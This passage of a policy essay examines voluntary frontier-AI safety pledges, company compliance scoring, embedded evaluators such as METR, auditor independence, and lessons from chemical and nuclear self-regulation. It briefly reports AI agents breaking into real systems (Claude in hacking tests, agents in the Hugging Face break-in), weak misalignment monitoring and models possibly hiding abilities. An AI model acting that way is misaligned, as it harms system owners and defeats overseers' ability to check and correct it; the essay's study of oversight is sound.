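Trump called the accord "morally binding" and, as Basu reports, compared it to a constitution. Courts can enforce a constitution, whereas this agreement depends on the signatories' consciences and concern for their reputations. That concern can be a strong motive, especially for companies asking investors and customers to trust them. But it works only when people find out about a breach, and a company could ignore a critical audit for months before anyone outside knew.

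Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and promised to name someone to oversee the agreement. He told reporters that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with people who misuse AI. Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission. That agency enforces the law against deceptive business practices and has acted against companies that broke their public promises about privacy. It would be the obvious federal agency to pursue a company for breaking the accord.

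### The December deadlines

On 3 December the White House announced the first dates for the accord. The six companies had agreed them with the government's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five steps for each company:

- By 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety.
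- By the same date, hire an external auditor.
- By the same date, announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- By that date, aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse calls these deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Stan says the pledges are still voluntary, which seems more accurate.

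The biggest gap is that the auditors have no deadline. A company could hire one on 31 December, adopt undemanding standards in January and receive the audit report in 2028 without breaking the pledge's timetable. The standards are also "internal", so six companies could each adopt different ones. A company that promises only to aim to hold a board meeting keeps its promise even if the meeting never takes place.

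The order of the steps is also odd, because the companies hire their auditors a month before they must have standards to audit against. This may be because finding an auditor takes time and an experienced one could point out weak standards early. However, an auditor who helps write the standards is less independent when judging the results.

Even so, the dates improve on the September text. From 1 January, journalists and legislators can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is, and a company that cannot answer will clearly have broken its pledge.

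### What each side gets

A pledge lets a government respond to public alarm within days and without a vote in the legislature. Trump was trying to calm Americans' fears about AI, but on the day of the lunch he also promised to "never stifle" its growth. The accord suited him particularly well because it let him announce safety measures without imposing any rules. Biden's administration instead used its pledge as a stopgap while it prepared an executive order. The British and South Korean governments got promises from foreign companies over which they had little legal power.

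Companies have a say in the wording, and Zuckerberg wrote the first draft. They can also hope that a pledge will reduce the demand for stricter rules and make customers trust them more. "Safety is how trust is earned," Huang said at the White House. Each company also gets some assurance that its rivals will pay for similar precautions.

The accord includes the sentence "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," which does not commit the signatories to support or oppose a law. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" and treated the matter as settled. The vague wording helped get both camps to sign, but it also allowed them to interpret the accord differently.

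### Speed and flexibility

The best practical argument for a pledge is that legislation is slow. The companies agreed on the accord in about a week, while Duball describes Congress as at an impasse. Speaker Johnson told reporters that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier House report on AI, and that consensus was "elusive".

Signing an accord quickly does not guarantee that action will follow quickly, though, and this one's first deadline falls three months after the lunch. Congress could also avoid some of the problem Johnson describes by writing a general duty into law and letting a regulator update the technical details.

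Shri Narayanan, a professor of engineering at the University of Southern California, defends the accord as a balance between regulation and the freedom to innovate, which he says companies also need to make their models safer. This is a serious point because if Congress had written the testing methods of 2023 into law, companies might have spent the next three years carefully testing single chatbots. The law would have done nothing about 1,200 agents working together.

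Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, is sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". Jia wants a way to ensure that the companies' intentions match the public interest, and warns that incidents like the recent hacks will have greater consequences as models improve. Narayanan and Jia could both be right, since a law could let companies choose their methods while still requiring outsiders to check the results.

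Trump also justified self-policing by saying that the models are "very complex" and that outsiders would find it very hard to get into them. But the accord requires every company to bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and the three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in learned a great deal in six days on site.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally prefers voluntary arrangements to regulation, gave the accord qualified approval. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Since Cato would be expected to support this approach, its reservations are more informative than its praise.

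### A trial run for law

Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start" and not the only thing the industry would ever do. On this view, a pledge lets companies and officials find out which rules work before a legislature makes them permanent. For instance, if the first audits show that auditors need access to unreleased models, a later law could require it.

State and European laws have built on the frameworks that spread after Seoul, which gives this argument some support. The federal record gives it much weaker support. In 2023 the White House described its pledge as "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and three years later the next administration responded to a series of break-ins with another pledge.

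Legislators also can learn very little from the accord as a trial if they cannot see the results. They could learn much more if the companies published their audit reports, or at least gave them to Congress.

### A common floor, with gaps

Huang said that the developers were "moving together as one", and Zuckerberg presented the accord as one that "the whole industry could come to". A shared accord helps a careful company, because it no longer has to pay for an auditor while its competitors go without one. But joining is voluntary, and Microsoft, Amazon and foreign developers have so far stayed out. A law would apply to every developer in its jurisdiction, including those that disliked the terms.

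When a pledge needs every company's consent, the least willing company has the most influence over how demanding the pledge is. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had been discussing a joint body to test models before deployment, but two weeks later they signed an accord that lets each company pick its own auditor. The six signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and those meetings could eventually lead to something stricter. Gan's model of competing labs suggests that even strict audits would not remove the reasons to race.

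Rugaber and colleagues report that some critics also disliked the accord's vague, broad language. For example, it calls for "robust" controls without defining the word. A defender could reply that the companies might have argued for months over a precise definition, and that the December deadlines have already made the accord somewhat more specific.

The Dumfries House Principles are vaguer still. King Charles III invited developers and others to a meeting in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that works on British-American relations, drafted ten principles. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft had signed them by early December 2026. The signatories agree to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep people in control of them. LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles are binding. No developer is likely to refuse publicly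 to sign them, which is a good reason to doubt that they will change what developers do.

### Whether pledges crowd out law

Alex Pascal of Harvard argues that the "only way" to reduce AI's harms to Americans is "robust legal liability, regulation" and a fundamental change in the race between developers. Liability gives companies a reason to take even precautions that no pledge mentions. But courts act only after harm has happened, so for the worst dangers, his case for regulation is stronger than his case for liability.

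A pledge could make regulation less likely if legislators decide the problem is already being handled. Sacks's reaction suggests that some people in the administration would welcome that outcome. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump opposes.

So far the accord does not seem to have ended the debate. LaCasse reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have since said how they think AI should be regulated, and that Bill Gates has called for a separate AI regulator with power over the major developers. In November, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged Clayton's task force to set strong security standards for AI agents. The accord may still have weakened the pressure for a law, since nobody can know what Congress would have done without it.

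Pledges can also support liability claims. OpenAI faces a lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in, in which the plaintiffs argue that the company is responsible even though its agents acted autonomously. If a signatory's model caused similar damage and the company had never hired the auditor it promised, the victims' lawyers could use the broken promise as evidence that it had been careless.

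## Checking whether companies keep their promises

A broken promise can embarrass a company or help a plaintiff in court only if somebody discovers it. Outsiders can read what companies publish, which takes few resources and covers many companies at once. They can also inspect a company's systems from the inside, which reveals much more but happens mostly under conditions the company sets.

### Scoring 16 companies from their own documents

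*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check of the 2023 White House pledge. It turns the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the pledge's own words. The promise to protect model weights, for example, becomes three questions: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it gives access only to staff who need it.

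A company earned a point on a question only if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had taken the action described. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish. Two researchers separately answered all 30 questions for all 16 companies. They agreed on 75.6% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest. They would have agreed about half the time if they had awarded the same share of points at random, so the pledge's wording left a lot of room for judgement.

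OpenAI scored highest with 25 of 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. The results section of the published paper gives an average of 53.3%, but versions of its abstract give 52%, 53% and 54%.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Part of this gap is probably due to differences in the companies' businesses, since the pledge set the same terms for OpenAI as for companies that hardly develop models. The five scored companies that later signed the September 2026 accord averaged 71%.

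Companies did best where a promise matched their commercial interests. All 16 described what their models could do, which is also good marketing. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and no company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI. The lowest average was for protecting model weights, at 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero. (One of the 11 is doubtful. Wang and colleagues list Palantir among the zeros in their text but give it full marks in a table, which would raise the average to 23%.)

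### How Anthropic got 24 points

Anthropic's score is a good example of how the method works.

| Promise | Anthropic's points | Average of the 16 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Have people attack its models to find dangers | 3 of 3 | 35% |
| Share information about risks | 4 of 4 | 53% |
| Protect model weights | 2 of 3 | 17% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 of 2 | 34% |
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 4 of 4 | 92% |
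| Publish reports on its models | 7 of 7 | 64% |
| Study risks to society | 2 of 4 | 55% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 0 of 3 | 35% |

Anthropic lost a point on model weights because its policy described tools for managing access but did not specifically state that the company restricted access to the weights, although it may well have done so. Its courses on using Claude did not count as education for students and workers because they were not aimed at either group.

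Other points were easy to earn. Anthropic got all four points for marking AI-generated sound and images because it made no models that produce them. Excluding those four points from both its score and the maximum, it would have 20 out of 26, or 77%. Half of the 16 companies made no such models, which explains most of the high average for this promise. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company also did something that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

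### What a company's silence shows

A company can score zero because it did nothing or because it published nothing. Only one of the eight promises required companies to publish anything, and describing security measures in detail could help a thief. But for each of the three questions about model weights, at least one company had published enough to earn the point, so the others could probably have revealed more without much danger.

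A company's silence is stronger evidence of a broken promise when companies that keep the promise usually publicise it. Suppose that four out of five companies protect their weights properly, but only half of those publish anything about it. A company that publishes nothing is still twice as likely to be keeping the promise as breaking it. If 95% of the companies that kept the promise published this, a silent company would be five times as likely to be breaking it as keeping it. Silence about security is therefore weak evidence of a breach, much weaker than silence about a safety test that would make the company look good.

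A high score also does not prove that the pledge worked, since a company might have taken the same steps without it. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges define what evidence would count as success and tailor their terms to each kind of company. They also want companies to report, perhaps six months after signing, what they have done and especially what they changed because of the pledge.

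Some companies have published accounts of their own compliance, which can be generous to themselves. Meta counted public documents about its models as sharing information with other companies and governments, while the researchers gave credit only for information that was not already public. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who find security flaws, but did not say that the programme covered its AI. More precise pledges would have prevented most of the disagreement in both cases.

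### Missing frameworks and a late report

The Seoul pledge's promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025 is easy for anyone to check. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies (December 2025 Update)* (2025) counted 12 companies that had published one by 9 December 2025, ten months after the deadline. By then, 20 companies had signed the pledge, 16 at the summit and four later.

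METR's list of published frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six companies that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework was for AI that runs on its devices. All six signatories of the September 2026 accord were among the twelve companies that had published frameworks, so the missing ones reveal little about the leading American developers. But several of the companies without a framework publish their models' weights, and mistakes are hardest to correct once the weights are public.

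Whether Google kept its promises with Gemini 2.5 Pro is more disputed. The company had promised in 2023 to report on major new models, but it let outsiders use this one in March 2025, about three weeks before publishing the first safety report on it. Google said this version was experimental and documentation would follow. In August, 60 British legislators accused the company of breaking the Seoul pledge. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers had examined the model.

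The dispute is largely about what counts as a release. Google's explanation is unconvincing because the experimental version was available to many more people than a small group of testers. A report published three weeks late can still help researchers, but it can't help anyone who wanted to object before the public began using the model.

### Rating the promises themselves

A company can publish its framework on time and still promise very little. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates the twelve published frameworks and finds many of their commitments so vague that readers struggle to predict what a company will decide, judge whether its planned response would be adequate, or tell whether it has kept its word. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every point would score 54%, triple the median score of about 18%. Most companies could therefore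 improve a great deal by adopting practices that others already use. But 54% is still far short of full marks, so on many points no company does well.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, publishes a broader index. A panel of experts grades companies on their conduct as well as their documents, including their plans for controlling very powerful AI. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+, and Meta got a D.

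OpenAI and Anthropic lead both this index and the scores by Wang and colleagues, but the two give very different impressions of how well companies are doing. Meta, for example, earned two-thirds of the available points for keeping its 2023 promises but a D from the index's panel. Both results can be right, because a company can keep undemanding promises and still take large risks. The index also depends more on the judgement of its graders, whom an advocacy group chooses. The scores are more useful for checking whether a company kept its word, but neither source is enough to establish whether the company is safe.

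### What reviewers find inside

Published documents can't show whether a filter works or what a company's own AI agents have been doing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that assessed the risk of misalignment in the agents these companies use internally. The exercise showed that four competitors would let the same outsider examine a sensitive subject. Except where METR noted otherwise, none of the companies removed anything important to the report's conclusions.

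METR then reviewed one company's argument in more detail. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, supports its case on misalignment with eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that they are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from the problems Anthropic knows about. The report also includes a review of this assessment written by the company's own model, Claude.

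In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause one, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

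METR and Anthropic both rated the risk as low, but their disagreement about the reasons is more important than their agreement about the rating. If a model is safe because it is well aligned, its successor may be safe too, whereas if it is safe because it lacks some ability, the next model may gain that ability and be unsafe.

In their review, Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that appeared only in the internal version of Anthropic's report. These led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Scoring public documents could not have revealed this problem.

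Preparing for an outside review can itself uncover problems. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of records, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR, an outside reviewer. Those records contained a fourth case, from January, which might have stayed hidden for much longer without METR's request. The company then searched about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

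### How much access reviewers get and what companies can cut

Jurkovic and colleagues call their October review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic has since given METR much more access. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six METR staff can now use nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. The company also gave them computers and a place to work. It cannot veto their risk analyses, but it can still require some redactions.

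The terms have varied a great deal from one investigation to the next.

| Investigation in 2026 | What the reviewers could use | What the company could do to the text | What it removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in | Over 70,000 messages and files, and six days on site | Remove confidential material | The reviewers noted any important cuts |
| Anthropic's case on misalignment (October) | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto the review or redact any part | Nothing |
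| AI's effect on the speed of Anthropic's research (November) | The private risk report and extensive other internal data | Redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Deeper access gives reviewers a better basis for their conclusions, but it can also leave the public with less of the evidence behind them.

METR reduced this problem in November by keeping the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see how much they have to take on trust. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

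The larger problem is that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic researchers were very unsure how to combine it. Other experts might interpret it differently, but they can't see it. A company that fears helping its rivals could still get a second opinion by showing the full evidence to another evaluator or a government body under the same secrecy rules.

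OpenAI has divided the work among more organisations. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works on an agreed range of questions and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

Having four assessors makes it less likely that all of them will miss the same problem, though a narrow scope could still prevent any of them from examining it. Even a short delay in publishing findings can matter because companies replace their models so quickly. If an assessor finds a flaw in October and publishes in December, customers may already be using the next model. The delay is easier to justify when publication would help an attacker exploit a flaw the company is still repairing.

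### Whether METR is independent enough

In September, Amodei called embedding evaluators the key step in verifying any promise to slow down, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has.

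The last objection is the hardest to answer. A bank cannot dismiss its government examiners because it dislikes their findings, but Anthropic could end METR's access. Doing so would bring bad publicity, especially after Anthropic promoted the arrangement so heavily, but METR could not stop it. METR also cannot order the company to fix a problem or delay a model.

The evidence on METR's ties to the industry is more mixed. METR has published critical reviews of Anthropic's arguments on automated research and misalignment, which an evaluator that only wanted to please its hosts would not have written. But outsiders cannot see which criticisms METR softened or left out, and its staff may unknowingly share assumptions with the people they evaluate.

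Few people understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them, and many of them know each other. A government that banned all such ties would lose many of the best evaluators. It could instead require evaluators to disclose their ties, keep people with close personal relationships off a given review, and bring in some reviewers from other fields.

### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

Embedded evaluators depend on employees who are willing to tell them where to look. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), the company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings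 "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's way of communicating about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

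These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. A researcher can have permission to talk to an evaluator and still break confidentiality rules through what they share or how they share it. The company needs these rules because its files contain trade secrets, customers' data and information that could help attackers. But a company can also enforce a broad secrecy rule selectively against people who cause trouble. To decide which happened here, an outsider would need to see the rules, the messages and how OpenAI treated other employees who acted similarly.

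Whoever is right, the dismissals could make evaluation less effective. An engineer who knows that a monitoring system has a gap, but isn't sure whether the rules allow telling METR, will probably keep quiet after watching three colleagues lose their jobs. METR may then never know to ask about it. A company can reduce this risk by stating in writing what staff may tell evaluators and by letting the evaluators, rather than managers, start the conversation. Whistleblower protection laws can help too, but an employee with an ordinary technical concern may not think of raising it as whistleblowing.

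### Who can audit the September accord

The six signatories of the September 2026 accord must each hire an outside checker by the end of December. Mascellino reports that this can be an "auditor or evaluator", so a company could comply by hiring either, though the two check different things. An evaluator such as METR investigates how dangerous a model is and whether the company's safety argument is convincing, while an auditor checks whether the company meets a stated standard.

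Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the checks, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with checks of very different quality. One might hire an experienced team and give it wide access, while the other might agree a narrow scope with a firm that helped design the controls it is assessing. Both would get an outside report, and customers could easily mistake the second for a general endorsement of the company's AI.

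Desai wants assessors to disclose their business ties before they start, use defined criteria, explain their methods and submit to independent quality review. They should also state in their reports what they left out. Desai also thinks checking a frontier developer takes both technical evaluators and assurance professionals, since neither group is automatically qualified to do the whole job. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals know how to test a company's controls and weigh the evidence for them.

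Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited assurance of this kind, as the article discloses. Stricter rules on qualifications and accreditation would probably bring the firm more work and could shut out competitors, including small nonprofits that know more about misalignment. Anyone can check the criticism of the accord by reading the text and seeing that the definitions are missing, but Desai's financial interest is a reason for caution about the remedy. If accreditation rewards experience with accounts and ordinary cybersecurity, a well-qualified auditor might confirm that every control is in place and never check whether the model is hiding its abilities.

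Assurance firms are already developing products for this market. Desai describes a joint offering from the AICPA, an American accountants' body, and the company AIUC. It combines SOC 2, a common type of examination of a company's controls, with technical tests of AI agents that the assessors repeat every quarter. Repeated testing suits AI better than an annual audit because models change quickly. But the offering would be more useful to a business choosing an AI customer-service agent than to a regulator worried about biological weapons, because they need to know about different dangers.

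An auditor paid by the company it audits also has a financial reason to be lenient. Suppose a firm earns $5 million a year from auditing a developer and expects to keep the contract for ten years unless it reports something embarrassing. Reporting an embarrassing problem could cost it up to $50 million in fees. The firm also has a reputation to protect, but outsiders can judge its work only if the problem later becomes public. A developer could weaken this incentive by hiring the auditor for a fixed term that it cannot cut short, or by having the independent board committee choose the auditor instead of the executives.

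The auditor still needs a standard to apply, and the accord does not supply one. The signatories may agree on a shared standard at their regular meetings, but the companies under audit would then have the main say in what their auditors look for.

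## How voluntary regulation has worked in other industries

Companies in other dangerous industries have also written their own safety rules and chosen who would check them, and researchers have had decades to study the results. The best studies compare firms that made a promise with similar firms that did not, because otherwise a promise can easily get too much credit. For example, American chemical plants cut their toxic emissions by nearly half between 1987 and 1996, so a company that signed a pledge and then halved its emissions did about as well as the industry as a whole.

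### The chemical industry's promise

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% by 1990. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examines Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program. Its six codes contained over 100 management practices but set no targets for results. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but it chose the amount, and could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. The industry association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so.

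To find out whether the programme worked, King and Lenox used the emissions reports that plants must file with the US Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous ones counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

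Members tended to be larger and better known than other chemical firms, and they polluted more for their size and type. They did not improve faster after joining. In the simpler analysis, they improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but few firms joined or left during the period, so this stricter test was based on little data.

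Dirty firms may have joined because they expected trouble cutting their pollution, which would make the programme look worse than it was. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to remove this bias, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They relied on the fact that a whole firm joins at once, while each plant has its own pollution. For example, if local pressure on a company's New Jersey plant persuades the company to join, its Louisiana plant joins too, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana.

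Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of that decline. The method assumes that cleaner technology does not spread between a company's plants. If it does, the method should make the programme look better than it was, so such spread can't easily explain the estimated increase.

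The exact figure is less certain. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a working paper by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger with a smaller sample, found a 7–9% rise in air pollution per employee, and only in some versions of the analysis. The published paper found a 15.1% rise in pollution per unit of plant size or output. Neither version found that the programme had reduced the average member's pollution.

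### Joining for cover

Adverse selection happens when a scheme attracts the firms that make it less trustworthy. Suppose that membership costs $1 million a year. A dirty firm gains $3 million from joining, because campaigners and courts treat members more leniently, while a clean firm gains only $0.5 million because it already has a good reputation, so only the dirty firm joins. Now suppose that members must also meet an emissions limit, which costs the dirty firm another $5 million and the clean firm nothing. The dirty firm leaves. Because membership now shows that a firm meets the limit, it might become worth $2 million to the clean firm, which would then join.

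Responsible Care had no such limit. Some firms did join for better reasons. Du Pont, for example, was so large that it had a lot to lose if the public turned against the whole industry. But other firms could benefit from the industry's improved reputation without doing much to earn it. Lenox (2004) calls this problem free riding in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*.

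Adverse selection explains which firms joined, but not why pollution would rise afterwards. The likelier reason is moral hazard, meaning that firms made less effort once membership protected them from criticism. Moral hazard is probably the bigger worry for frontier AI. Nearly all the leading American developers sign the main pledges, so it is hard to tell from a signature which of them are careless, but any of them could become less careful after signing.

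### Fewer accidents, perhaps

The evidence on accidents is much more favorable to Responsible Care. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the reduction was only 0.66 accidents, or roughly 15% of the same starting rate. Even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

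It is unclear why the same programme would reduce accidents but not pollution. One plausible reason is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, injures its own workers and gets into the news, while routine emissions harm neighbours who may never learn where they came from. If so, a pledge works best when it helps companies avoid something they already fear. An AI developer would be more likely to keep a promise to protect its model weights from theft than a promise to stop its customers from using the model to harm other people.

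### What outside certification added

By 2002 the chemical association had accepted that self-assessment was not credible enough. It made certification by independent auditors mandatory from 2005, according to a draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). Every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years.

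Third-party certification seems to have changed very little. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 sites over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. Both studies could have missed a small benefit. Certification also had less to add by then, because laws and regulations covered 75% of the programme's original activities in 2002, up from 13% in 1988.

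The auditors' task may matter more. They certified that a company had a system for setting and pursuing goals and could show progress, but they did not require any particular level of emissions. The September 2026 accord on AI has a similar weakness, because its audits rely on each company's own standards.

Audits of this kind sometimes work. ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, also certifies systems rather than results. Vidovic and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, report that the two most systematic studies of ISO 14001 found that certified sites cut pollution more than uncertified ones. Of the studies of voluntary programmes they reviewed, five found that the programmes reduced pollution, five found no benefit, and two, both on Responsible Care, found that members did worse. The programmes that failed had relied on companies to monitor themselves.

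### How nuclear utilities inspect each other

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania. That December, on the advice of a presidential commission, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. They had a strong reason to care about each other's safety, because the public blamed the whole industry for one company's accident. That reaction helped stop the industry's expansion for three decades.

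Around 2010 the institute inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Each team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on long-term loan from the industry, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying the site's data and two weeks at the plant, where they watched operators handle simulated emergencies. The institute matched industry salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they were inspecting.

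Each site received a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year the institute's president privately read out the grades to the chief executives of all 26 utilities, and those whose plants had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A plant graded 5 had to shut down. The utilities' joint insurer also used the grades to charge safer plants less. A utility that left the institute would probably have lost its insurance.

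The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission made the institute much more powerful. In the 1980s inspectors found serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including workers asleep on the job, and the owner's response did not satisfy them. The commission ordered the plant to close. When the owner proposed a plan to reopen, a panel of industry experts convened by the institute condemned it, and several top executives eventually lost their jobs.

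American nuclear plants have become safer since the 1980s, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that industry leaders credited self-regulation for the change. But nobody can measure how much the industry's self-regulatory institute contributed. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries nearly every firm usually joins such a programme at once, which leaves no outsiders for comparison. Federal oversight and reactor operators' experience could also explain some of the progress. The Union of Concerned Scientists has criticised some of the institute's inspections as too lenient and asked whether an inspector funded by the industry can be impartial.

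There are good reasons to expect the nuclear model to work, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence against early Responsible Care. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a White House commission considered a similar institute for offshore drilling. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, wanted any such body to add to strong federal regulation, not replace it.

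### Promises under surveillance

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to see which of those that had promised to police themselves went on to improve. Sites were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. Sites with a poor record of obeying the law, where self-regulation could have done the most good, were much less likely to follow through.

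Short and Toffel also found better results when companies had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. This seems to conflict with Andrew King's view, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes use outside pressure, including the threat of regulation, to discipline their members. Both can be true, because a company that signs in response to an official's immediate threat may do only enough to satisfy the official, while one that expects regular inspections has a lasting reason to keep its word.

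Involving a regulator does not help much by itself. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission started a voluntary programme that left the largest investment banks to assess their own risks. The banks badly underestimated what a fall in house prices would do to them. In 2008 the commission's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme and called it "fundamentally flawed".

### Which of these conditions frontier AI meets

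The same few conditions separate the stronger programmes from the weaker ones. The table compares the original Responsible Care programme and the nuclear institute with frontier AI in December 2026.

| Condition | Responsible Care before 2002 | Nuclear institute | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable duties | No required level of emissions, but public data on them | Grades based partly on safety statistics | Dates for hiring auditors, but no agreed measure of danger |
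| Outside checks | None required | The institute, the regulator and insurers | Evaluators and auditors that companies choose |
| Sanctions | Expulsion, which the association never used | Peer pressure, dearer insurance, closure | None in the pledges |
| Credible threat of law | Regulation that grew over time | A regulator that could close a plant | Some state and European law, but no general federal law |
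| Shared reputation | Strong after Bhopal | Strong after Three Mile Island | Partial |

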